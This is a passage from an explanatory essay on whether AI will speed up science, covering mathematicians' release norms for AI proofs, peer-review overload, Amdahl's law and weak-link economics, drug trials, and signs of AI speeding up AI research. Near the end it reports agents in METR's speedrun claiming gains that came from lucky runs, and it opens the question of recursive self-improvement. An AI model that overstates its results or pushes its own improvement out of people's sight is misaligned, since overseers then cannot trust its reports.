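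AGMAI received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. It first asks companies to stop testing models on advanced problems if other researchers cannot use those models. If companies continue, the advice recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a paper post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the paper, the company should have its models search for earlier work to cite and rewrite the proof in a normal mathematical style. The company should also help to pay for the work of understanding the proof, through existing non-profit bodies that decide who receives the money.

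OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts a week later, and followed the advice only in part.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Publish the prompts | OpenAI did not publish them |
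| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | OpenAI gave a rough total of problems tried, but no list of failures |

Mathematicians disagree about whether understanding should come first. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials. But he thinks some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to understand, and he did not want to call either attitude wrong. Gowers, who also belongs to the advisory group, worries that mathematics could become bitterly divided.

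Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and fills thousands of pages. He accepts that a community may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof.

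Signatures and promises measure opinion, but mathematicians may still use results whose origin they dislike. Within months, several papers had built on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. By contrast, experts had not yet reviewed most of the October manuscripts. Mathematicians may have been more willing to study one famous result than hundreds of unfamiliar ones that arrived on the same day. A few users are therefore enough to produce results, but other people can review and build on only so many at a time.

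### The case that AI could slow science

The only drawback of unread results discussed so far is that nobody benefits from them. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that wide use of AI could actively harm science. Their conclusion rests on several premises, some much better supported than others.

The production–progress paradox is that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures cited, stayed constant or slowed. Scientists asked to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated later ones about as important as earlier ones, despite the huge growth in funding. In 1970 about 90% of prize-winning discoveries were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only about half were. Each measure has faults. For example, one that uses citations to identify disruptive research does not count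 AlphaFold as disruptive. There is strong evidence that each paper or researcher now contributes less progress than before, but weaker evidence that total progress has slowed.

The next premise is that the growing number of papers itself slows progress. Scientists can read only so many papers, so in a crowded field they concentrate on those that are already famous and miss new ideas. Universities also reward people for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects. If so, AI that makes papers easier to write will slow progress further. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a toll booth.

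This premise is harder to establish, because the fields with the most papers may also be those where the easy discoveries have already been made. Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of easy discoveries can explain only part of the slowdown within fields, since new instruments and methods keep opening new fields. But if hard problems are the main cause, an AI that can solve some of them would help even if it also produced many dull papers.

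They also argue that AI introduces errors faster than scientists correct them, and they have more direct evidence for this. Before language models were common, reviewers had found errors in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Another review examined over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool, because of methodological flaws. Referees rarely examine the code behind a paper, and often they can't. Authors promised to share their data and code for 1,800 biomedical papers but did not do so for 93% of them. Researchers who build on a faulty result lose time, and the fault may stay hidden for years.

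Another danger is that scientists with an AI that predicts well might keep a wrong theory for too long. Astronomers who believed that the Sun and planets circled the Earth could predict planetary motion accurately, because they added small extra circles whenever a prediction failed. Better predictions alone would not have led them to put the Sun at the centre. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity behind them.

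How much this matters depends on what people want from a field. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in weather forecasting, practical outcomes may matter more than understanding. AI can also suggest better theories. The equation that a language model found for the mouse visual cortex led neuroscientists to a mathematical explanation of why the standard curve had failed.

Their remaining premise is that a field can suffer when someone solves its main problems too quickly. The mathematician William Thurston proved many of the most important theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians then told one another to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and students stopped studying it. Thurston thought many interesting questions remained. He partly blamed his own writing, which newcomers found hard to follow, and partly a system that gives credit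 for proving theorems but little for explaining them.

Mathematicians left the field even though Thurston's theorems were correct, so a perfect proof checker would not have prevented the exodus. One mathematician's account of one field is weak evidence, but an AI company that proves hundreds of theorems at once could cause the same exodus from many fields at the same time.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect AI to spread slowly in the economy but too quickly in science. A company that sells a faulty product loses customers, so it has a reason to test AI before using it. A scientist who publishes a faulty paper often gets credit for it and suffers no penalty. Scientists can therefore adopt AI long before journals and universities learn to control its errors.

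A reader of the essay objected that it answers predictions about future AI with facts about the language models of July 2025. The objection is stronger now, at least in mathematics, where Lean can reject an AI's faulty proofs. But Lean cannot get people to read more papers or keep students in a field, so those parts of the essay's argument still apply to better AI.

### Studies of papers written with AI

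Scientists adopted AI quickly even before language models became popular. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Duede and colleagues, which found that the number of papers using AI quadrupled across 20 fields between 2012 and 2022. They also cite a study of six fields by Hao and colleagues, which found that papers using AI were more likely to solve known problems within existing paradigms and less likely to raise new ones.

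That comparison does not show that AI made the researchers less original. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and it works best on problems with plenty of data and a clear objective, which are often well known. The same pattern could therefore appear even if AI had not changed anyone's choice of topic. A study that followed the same scientists before and after they adopted AI would be more informative, but it could still mislead if people adopt AI because they are changing topic. Only an experiment that gave randomly chosen scientists earlier access could settle whether AI caused the difference.

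Even if AI steers scientists towards known problems, that won't necessarily slow progress, because solving known problems, such as Erdős's conjectures or how to cure Alzheimer's disease, is also progress. Harm is likely only if so many scientists move to problems suited to AI that too few are left to find new ones.

Evidence about the volume of papers comes mainly from computer science, where AI tools arrived early. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the computer science section of the preprint site arXiv began accepting survey articles only after successful peer review, because AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. A study reported in *Nature* found that AI had generated 21% of the peer reviews for a major AI conference. These findings may not hold in fields where each paper needs months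 of laboratory work.

### When submissions double and reviewers do not

Ma attributes the problem to AI making papers much easier to write but not much easier to check. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which deterred many people who had nothing to report. Reviewers can keep up only while the total time needed to check papers stays within the time they have.

Suppose a field's journals receive 1,000 papers a month, half of them sound, and reviewers have time to read exactly 1,000. The reviewers accept 90% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones. Each month the journals then publish 450 sound papers and 50 unsound ones, so 90% of published papers are sound.

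AI now doubles submissions to 2,000 a month, but only 20% of the extra papers are sound, so the total is 700 sound papers and 1,300 unsound ones. The journals can let the queue grow, ask reviewers to spend half as long on each paper, or use an AI screen to discard some papers before review. In the table, hurried reviewers accept 80% of sound papers and 25% of unsound ones. The AI screen lets through 90% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones.

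| Situation | Papers reviewed each month | Sound papers published | Unsound papers published | Share of published papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Same care, growing queue | 1,000 | 315 | 65 | 83% |
| Half the time per paper | 2,000 | 560 | 325 | 63% |
| AI screen, then careful review | 890 | 567 | 26 | 96% |

If journals let the queue grow, they publish 30% fewer sound papers each month, even though scientists write 40% more of them, because unsound papers take up reviewers' time. The queue grows by 1,000 papers a month, so after a year a new paper waits a year for review. If reviewers hurry instead, journals publish more sound papers, but more than a third of the papers they publish are unsound.

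The harm depends heavily on the quality of the extra papers. If half of them were sound, as with the original ones, careful reviewers would still approve 450 sound papers a month, and the only harm would be the wait. Scientists can also post a paper online before review, as mathematicians and physicists usually do, so a result can spread while the paper is in the queue. But readers then have to judge the paper themselves, and a thousand readers doing that takes far more total work than a single review by two referees.

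According to Premise 4, a few successful users can benefit everyone. This depends on other users not getting in their way. In this example, people who use AI badly delay a scientist who uses it well, because they all wait in the same queue.

### Whether AI and institutions can keep up

AI can also check papers, and in the example a screen that catches 80% of unsound papers more than solves the problem. Real screens may be much weaker. Ma cites tests in which automatic systems caught far too few of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts. If the screen caught only 20% of unsound papers, 1,670 papers a month would still need human review, and the queue would grow by 670 a month. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are as good at catching the errors the screen misses as they are at catching any others. If the same fluent writing fools both AI and human readers, more unsound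 papers will be published.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help. They mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use it to look for flaws in research papers, and suggest using AI to review scientists' code. Code is a promising place to start because a computer can run it and compare the output with the paper's claims.

Ma doubts that better AI will be enough on its own. The best systems may write sound papers, but a company that sells fake papers can keep using a cheap one. A better writing tool also lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checking tool still has to examine each one. The second point is weaker when checking is automatic and takes little effort. Lean can check the thousandth proof as soundly as the first, so formal proofs wait mainly for people to decide which are worth reading.

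For other sciences, Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that lists its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows which of them support or contradict each other. The author makes it once, and every later reader can go straight to a doubtful step. Ma has built only a prototype, and careless authors could ask an AI to produce a convincing blueprint as easily as a convincing paper, though a false link between a claim and its evidence might be easier to spot in a diagram than in 30 pages of prose.

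Institutions can also change what they reward. Narayanan and Kapoor note that earlier attempts to reduce the pressure to publish have consistently failed, because people soon learn to exploit any new measure and real progress often becomes visible too late to help a hiring committee. But they see some hope, because some AI researchers now put their names to nearly 100 papers a year, and once papers are that easy to produce, universities may have to stop counting them.

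In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard University for two days. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommended that departments give less credit for being first to prove a result, especially when an AI could find the argument with little effort, and more credit for explaining proofs, asking good questions and maintaining shared libraries of formal mathematics. They also recommended that a paper using a result cite the most helpful account of it, even if someone else proved it first.

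These changes would address the problem Thurston described, because a young mathematician could build a career on explaining theorems that an AI had already proved. They are only recommendations so far, and Harvard CMSA expects many of them to give faculty more work at first. Credit for explanations could also have the same problem as credit for papers, since AI can write explanations too. The summit's answer is that, unless a paper spells out who did what, its authors should understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even when a computer has checked the proof. Mathematicians who followed that rule could publish AI-assisted work only as fast as they could understand it.

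## Whether speeding up some tasks speeds up science

Premise 5 is that speeding up narrow tasks speeds up science as a whole. Whether it does depends on how much other work remains and whether anything can substitute for that work. For example, if mathematicians have to understand a proof before they publish it, finding proofs faster shortens only part of their work.

### Steps that follow one another

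Suppose a project takes 100 weeks. Reading, coding and data analysis take 30 of them, experiments take the other 70, and each step has to wait for the one before. If AI made the first 30 weeks' work instantaneous, the project would take 70 weeks and run 100/70 = 1.43 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times as fast:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

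| Share of project time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI already does 30% of the work ten times as fast, making that part instantaneous would barely speed up the whole project. Having AI take over more of the steps would help far more.

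The time counted for an unreliable AI has to include failed attempts and checking. If checking took 10 weeks in the example, the project would take 80 weeks and be only 1.25 times as fast. If checking took 30 weeks, the AI would save no time.

AI can increase the number of projects a scientist runs by more than it speeds up each one. Suppose the 100-week project needs only 40 weeks of a scientist's attention, because the experiments mostly run by themselves, and AI saves 30 of those weeks. The scientist could then run four times as many projects, each lasting 70 weeks, if the laboratory had the space and money. If the laboratory was already full, the scientist would have more free time but could not run more projects at once.

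### Weak links

The calculation above treats every step as fixed. In practice, people can often make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another, and economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use it to model the US economy. Their production function, written here as a sum over tasks, is:

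Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Yᵢ = kᵢ × Kᵢ + lᵢ × Lᵢ

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, αᵢ is the task's weight, and Z stands for other influences on productivity. Machines (Kᵢ) or people (Lᵢ) can do each task, with productivities kᵢ and lᵢ, and firms use whichever costs less.

If σ equals 1, the tasks multiply together, and an unlimited amount of one task gives unlimited output. In Agrawal and colleagues' equation, for example, doubling any one stage of research doubles the total output. If σ is below 1, each task limits output, however productive the others become. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks and one becomes infinitely productive. Output doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises by only 35% if σ is 0.3.

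Jones and Tonetti assume σ is 0.3. Most studies of how easily machines replace labour find an elasticity below 1, and one review of them finds an average of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also point to spending on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. This is reasonable evidence about the economy as a whole, but none of it measures σ within research.

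### What unlimited software would add

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Suppose AI made the supply of it unlimited. Each group of tasks contributes to the sum in the production function in proportion to its share of income. Because the exponent inside the brackets is negative, software's contribution falls to zero as the amount of software becomes infinite, which leaves 98% of the sum. Raising that to the outer power gives the change in output, where s is software's share:

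New output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%, which is the figure Chad Jones (2026) gives in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk based on the model. If σ is 0.3, the value used in the paper, output rises by only 0.9%.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
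| Software (2% of output) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour (a third of output) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for an AI that does its tasks instantly, except that it uses a share of income instead of a share of time.

The calculation holds everything else in the economy fixed, including the ideas that researchers could develop with unlimited software, so it provides little information about science. Jones and Tonetti use a larger model that includes ideas.

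### Slow growth that can still explode

In the larger model, new ideas make machines and people more productive. The extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas. Doubling research spending doubles the flow of new ideas. But discoveries get harder as ideas accumulate, so doubling the stock of ideas cuts the flow to a quarter if spending stays the same.

Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines have taken over tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti then projected two futures. In one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, machines in every industry improve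 as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The slower future looks the same for about 75 years whether or not a few tasks remain impossible to automate. In the faster future, growth in the model explodes and income becomes infinite. In newer projections from Chad Jones's talk, growth in the faster future reaches 13% by 2040.

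These projections are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic". If firms had automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the smallest gap consistent with the data for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1 points. The model uses the same production process for research as for everything else, so it cannot represent an AI that is much better at research than at other work.

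### Weak links inside research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to research, asking how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if machines took over more tasks or did them better. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields suggests an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field, but it compared teams of people, so the estimate may not hold for machines.

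About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything this third pays for, a third of the weak links would disappear, which would multiply progress by 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5. Laboratories would also no longer need to spend money on those tasks, so they could spend 1.5 times as much on people. Together the two effects would multiply progress by 2.25.

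Even this is too optimistic, because much of the money pays for buildings, materials, microscopes and particle accelerators, which intelligence alone cannot replace. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Gains could be much larger if machines also took over work that people do now. The table shows the most a laboratory could gain if machines became infinitely good at all the tasks they performed.

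| Share of current human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 53% | 10 |
| 90% | 225 |

If machines took over less than about half of researchers' current tasks, they could not make progress ten times as fast, however intelligent they were. If they took over 80%, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough for that speedup. The range of tasks machines can do therefore matters more than how well they do a few of them.

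None of this requires AI to be as reliable as a person. Benjamin Jones suggests measuring a machine's productivity as correct solutions per dollar. By that measure, a laboratory should use the machine wherever it produces more correct solutions than a person would for the same money. Where checks are expensive (premise 2), an AI with a low success rate will rarely do so, and the task stays with people and becomes a weak link that limits how far AI can speed up the whole field.

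The share of tasks that AI can do also varies among fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, whereas drug development and particle physics need many experiments. Benjamin Jones proposes measuring the share with benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system in the original 2025 test could do 21% of them, though newer models would probably do better.

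Modest speed-ups can still matter a lot. If AI permanently made productivity grow 1.44 times as fast, at 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

### How long drugs take and how often they fail

Drug development illustrates these limits. The times and pass rates below are rounded from averages that the trade group BIO published for 2011 to 2020.

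| Stage | What it tests | Time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, in a small group of people | 2 years | 50% |
| Phase II | Whether the drug seems to work in patients | 4 years | 30% |
| Phase III | Whether it works in a larger group, usually against a placebo or existing treatment | 3 years | 60% |
| Regulatory review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 1 year | 90% |

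Multiplying the pass rates shows that about 8% of drugs that enter trials win approval, and the successful ones take about ten years.

Suppose that finding a target, designing a molecule and testing it in animals take another five years. If AI made these steps instantaneous, each new drug would reach patients in 10 years instead of 15. But if companies could run only as many trials as before, the number of drugs approved each year would eventually return to its old level.

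Running more trials is difficult because they need volunteers. Tomašev and colleagues note that trouble recruiting and keeping patients often delays trials or ends them early. AI may help find suitable patients, but it could also make recruitment harder if it produced treatments for narrower groups, because each trial would have fewer eligible people. A new drug must also improve on the growing number of existing treatments, and a smaller improvement takes a larger trial to detect.

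### Better candidates instead of faster trials

AI could help more by improving the drugs that enter trials. If each drug were twice as likely to pass all its trials, companies would get twice as many approvals from the same number of candidates, even if no trial got shorter. The table follows 100 candidates and counts each phase as one trial.

| | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III | Approved | Trials run | Approvals per 100 trials |
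|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pass rates | 50 | 15 | 8.1 | 165 | 4.9 |
| Phase I pass rate rises from 50% to 90% | 90 | 27 | 14.6 | 217 | 6.7 |
| Phase II pass rate rises from 30% to 60% | 50 | 30 | 16.2 | 180 | 9.0 |

Doubling the Phase II pass rate doubles the number of approvals. Approvals per trial only nearly double, because more drugs go on to Phase III trials. Raising the Phase I pass rate to 90% helps less, because many of the extra drugs fail in Phase II.

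The evidence so far suggests that AI has mainly improved results in Phase I trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, far above the industry average, and about 40% had passed Phase II, close to the average. But only about ten molecules had finished Phase II, so the true Phase II success rate could easily be from 15% to 70%.

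One plausible explanation is that AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. Passing Phase II also depends on choosing a target that matters in the disease, and no quick test can confirm that.

### Rentosertib

The most advanced test of an AI-chosen target is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says that the company used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate the molecule. In Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, the company also credits AI with shortening the search for candidate molecules.

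Early results are promising but limited. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* describes a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while the placebo group could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about as common on placebo as on the drug. The patients were divided among several doses and a placebo, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is a short time in a chronic disease.

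Insilico then chose to skip Phase IIb, the larger trial that would normally come next, and go straight to Phase III in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Skipping it saves time but raises the risk that Phase III will fail. A company could make the same choice for a drug designed without AI.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient had received a dose in the Phase III trial. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is how much breathing capacity patients lose over that year, which a better AI could not shorten. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions", which means 2029 or 2030.

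*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, who says the drug would be "the first and only of its kind" if it beat standard treatment and changed the course of the disease. Such a result would matter greatly to patients but would be weak evidence that AI chooses better drugs, because about 60% of all drugs that reach Phase III pass it. Researchers would need results from dozens of AI-discovered drugs to tell whether their success rate was higher.

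### Working where checks are fast

Critics of the weak-link view object that researchers can change what they work on. If AI makes mathematics and software much easier than biology, funders and scientists can move towards problems that a computer can check. Oettl points out that AI can run the whole cycle of software research, including testing, thousands of times without touching the physical world, but can't do that for drugs or computer chips.

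There is good evidence that fields where results can be checked quickly move faster. In mathematics, AI went from rare successes on minor problems to formally checked proofs of famous conjectures within about a year. But progress in these fields cannot always replace progress elsewhere, since a new theorem does little for someone who needs a cancer drug. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Slow progress on one disease limits gains in health in a similar way, since someone cured of heart disease can still die of cancer.

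Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve productivity across all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong incentives to work on whatever holds them back most. The argument is reasonable, but Coey offers no data, and drug development is a discouraging example. Companies have had every reason to make it cheaper, yet the cost of each approved drug has kept rising. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion per drug.

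### Replacing experiments or removing a bottleneck

Better predictions can make some experiments unnecessary, which would shorten the slow part of a project instead of only speeding up the rest. There is solid evidence of this at early stages. In the scorpion-toxin project, Claude discarded more than 300,000 protein designs, so no laboratory had to make them.

The evidence is much weaker for late stages. AlphaFold's users seem to have done more structural experiments, but Benjamin Jones thinks the tool's effect on drug design as a whole has been small. No AI model can yet predict a drug's effects in patients well enough to replace a Phase III trial. If one could, AI could speed up drug development much more, but researchers would first need many completed trials to show that the model's predictions were right.

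A single discovery can also remove a bottleneck for a whole field, so counting the tasks that AI speeds up may understate its effect. Cheap genome sequencing, for example, lets biologists study questions that would have been too expensive to study 25 years ago. Jones and Tonetti's own results also support this view, since they attribute most growth to removing weak links. They estimate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

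However, removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. DNA sequencing got cheaper, but drug development kept getting more expensive because companies still had to run trials. No AI discovery has yet clearly removed a major bottleneck across an experimental science, although AlphaFold comes close for protein structures. The historical evidence makes such breakthroughs plausible but doesn't show how often AI will produce them.

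### Whether the models assume automation that is too slow

Coey also questions whether past data can be used to predict how AI will behave. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research gets harder at a fixed rate, but AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The model also assumes that either a machine or a person does each task, but people often use AI to do their own tasks better. If AI helped with the tasks people still do, those tasks would hold back progress less.

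There is some evidence for this last point. Experts who work with AI can sometimes finish a proof or an analysis much faster than they would alone, even when the AI often fails. Coey's other suggestions are harder to test. One is to add "digital workers" to the model. Companies could increase the number of these workers by investing in them, so slow growth in the human workforce would matter less. Another is to treat ideas about AI separately from other ideas, so that the model can represent AI improving itself. Coey concedes that suggesting these changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

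The blog Bayesian Investor argues that the whole economy will automate sooner than Chad Jones expects. The post predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030 and that annual growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. It criticises Jones and Tonetti for using data that end between 2017 and 2023, before recent advances could have had much effect, and cites the rapid growth of METR's time horizons.

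METR's trend is evidence of faster automation, but it covers only work done on a computer. It shows little about how soon a robot could rewire an old building or care for a confused patient at night, two of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades. The post's forecast also depends on machines that do general physical work as well as people. If they arrive, weak links will matter much less, but the AI speeding up science will no longer be one that succeeds only at narrow tasks.

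## How much reliability transformative impact requires

AI could transform the economy or society through discoveries in other fields, by speeding up research on AI itself, or by taking over ordinary work. Premise 6, that faster science would be transformative, covers only the first two. Each route needs a different level of reliability, mainly because errors are easier to find in some kinds of work than in others, and missed errors do different amounts of harm.

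| | Discoveries outside AI | Faster AI research | Broad automation of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed | A few per cent can be enough where checks are cheap (evidence from proofs and protein designs) | Low where a program scores the result, higher where an expert has to judge it (judgement) | Often above 90%, and above 99% where errors are very costly (judgement) |
| Available check | Proof checkers, laboratory tests or clinical trials (evidence) | Automatic scores for many tasks, expensive training runs for others (evidence) | Review by a worker or customer, sometimes only after the work takes effect (judgement) |
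| Users needed | Perhaps thousands of specialists (judgement) | Research staff at a few companies (judgement) | Millions of workers, in most industries (judgement) |
| Delay between a result and its effect | Days for a weather forecast, about ten years of trials and review for a drug (evidence) | Weeks to months, until the next model comes out (judgement) | None for a single task, but decades for the economy if AI spreads as electricity did (judgement) |

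### Which discoveries could be big enough

Very few single results could change an economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Suppose energy accounts for 6% of output and a discovery made it free and unlimited. Under the weak-link formula for unlimited software, with an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by about 6%, or about three years of growth at 2%. The gain would be larger if cheap energy led to new industries, but people would have to invent and build those too.

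GDP is a poor measure of gains in health. A treatment that prevented most cancers would improve people's lives far more than GDP would show, and it could be worth pursuing even at a very low success rate. If the treatment were worth $1 trillion and each candidate cost $2 billion to test in full, testing would pay on average at any success rate above 0.2%. At that rate, however, companies would have to test an average of 500 candidates to find one that worked. Each test would take about ten years, and the trials would compete for patients.

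The AI's success rate therefore matters less for this route than the time and cost of the steps that follow a discovery. A better method of training AI could take effect much sooner, because a developer can use it in its next model without waiting for a clinical trial or a new power station.

### Why AI research suits an AI that often fails

Much of AI research consists of changing a program and measuring whether it improved. A researcher might try to make a model answer faster on the same hardware, or train it to the same standard with less computing power. Software can score both results automatically. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and their customers benefit from an improvement without knowing about it.

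Some of this research is expensive to check. METR (2026) points out that developers may not know how well a new pretraining method works at full scale until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. They test it on small models first, but a method that works on those can fail on a large one. Checking is cheaper for the later stages of training and for the efficiency of finished models.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, to measure how well agents do this work. The contest is relevant to larger models, since Muon, a training method invented for it, is now widely used. METR's agents started from a record of about 86 seconds. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work.

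METR then ran six agents to find what it calls the expenditure horizon, the amount of spending beyond which people would achieve more for the same money. These horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. People would achieve about a 1.2% improvement for $3,000, so even the best agents were cheaper than people only for roughly the first 1% of improvement.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured the final programs again, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. Training times vary by chance, and the first two agents had mistaken lucky runs for improvements. An automatic score can therefore have a high false acceptance rate unless someone repeats the measurement.

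Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper AI models would have saved little. METR thinks a better setup would cut costs considerably but would probably not increase the largest improvement the agents could find. The test covers one problem and agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborated" in more than 90% of the work, meaning it could do large parts under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

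The index depends on Claude's judgement of its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

The index also measures how much Claude takes part in research, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took 26% of the time, and AI made that work instant without affecting the rest, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks would add to that speedup, but the index does not measure by how much.

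OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. By mid-August 2026, they were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work in its research organisation. But OpenAI found that over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

AI can still speed up research despite such interventions. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves nearly six hours. But the saving disappears if the researcher has to watch the agent closely to know when to step in, and we cannot tell from the number of interventions which case is more common.

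Researchers may also speed up one step without speeding up the whole research process. OpenAI's staff write more code and run more experiments than before, but its computing capacity has also grown, which could explain some of the extra experiments. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what its agents write. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

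The public record is mixed too. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people were finding software security flaws much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster. Progress in optimisation, the area closest to AI research, had not sped up dramatically. AI companies may be keeping some discoveries secret, so the true pace could be higher.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI progress has accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People can produce that kind of acceleration without much help from AI, so it is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

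### Whether faster AI research could sustain itself

If better AI makes researchers more productive, they can build still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. In their simplest version, it depends on three quantities:

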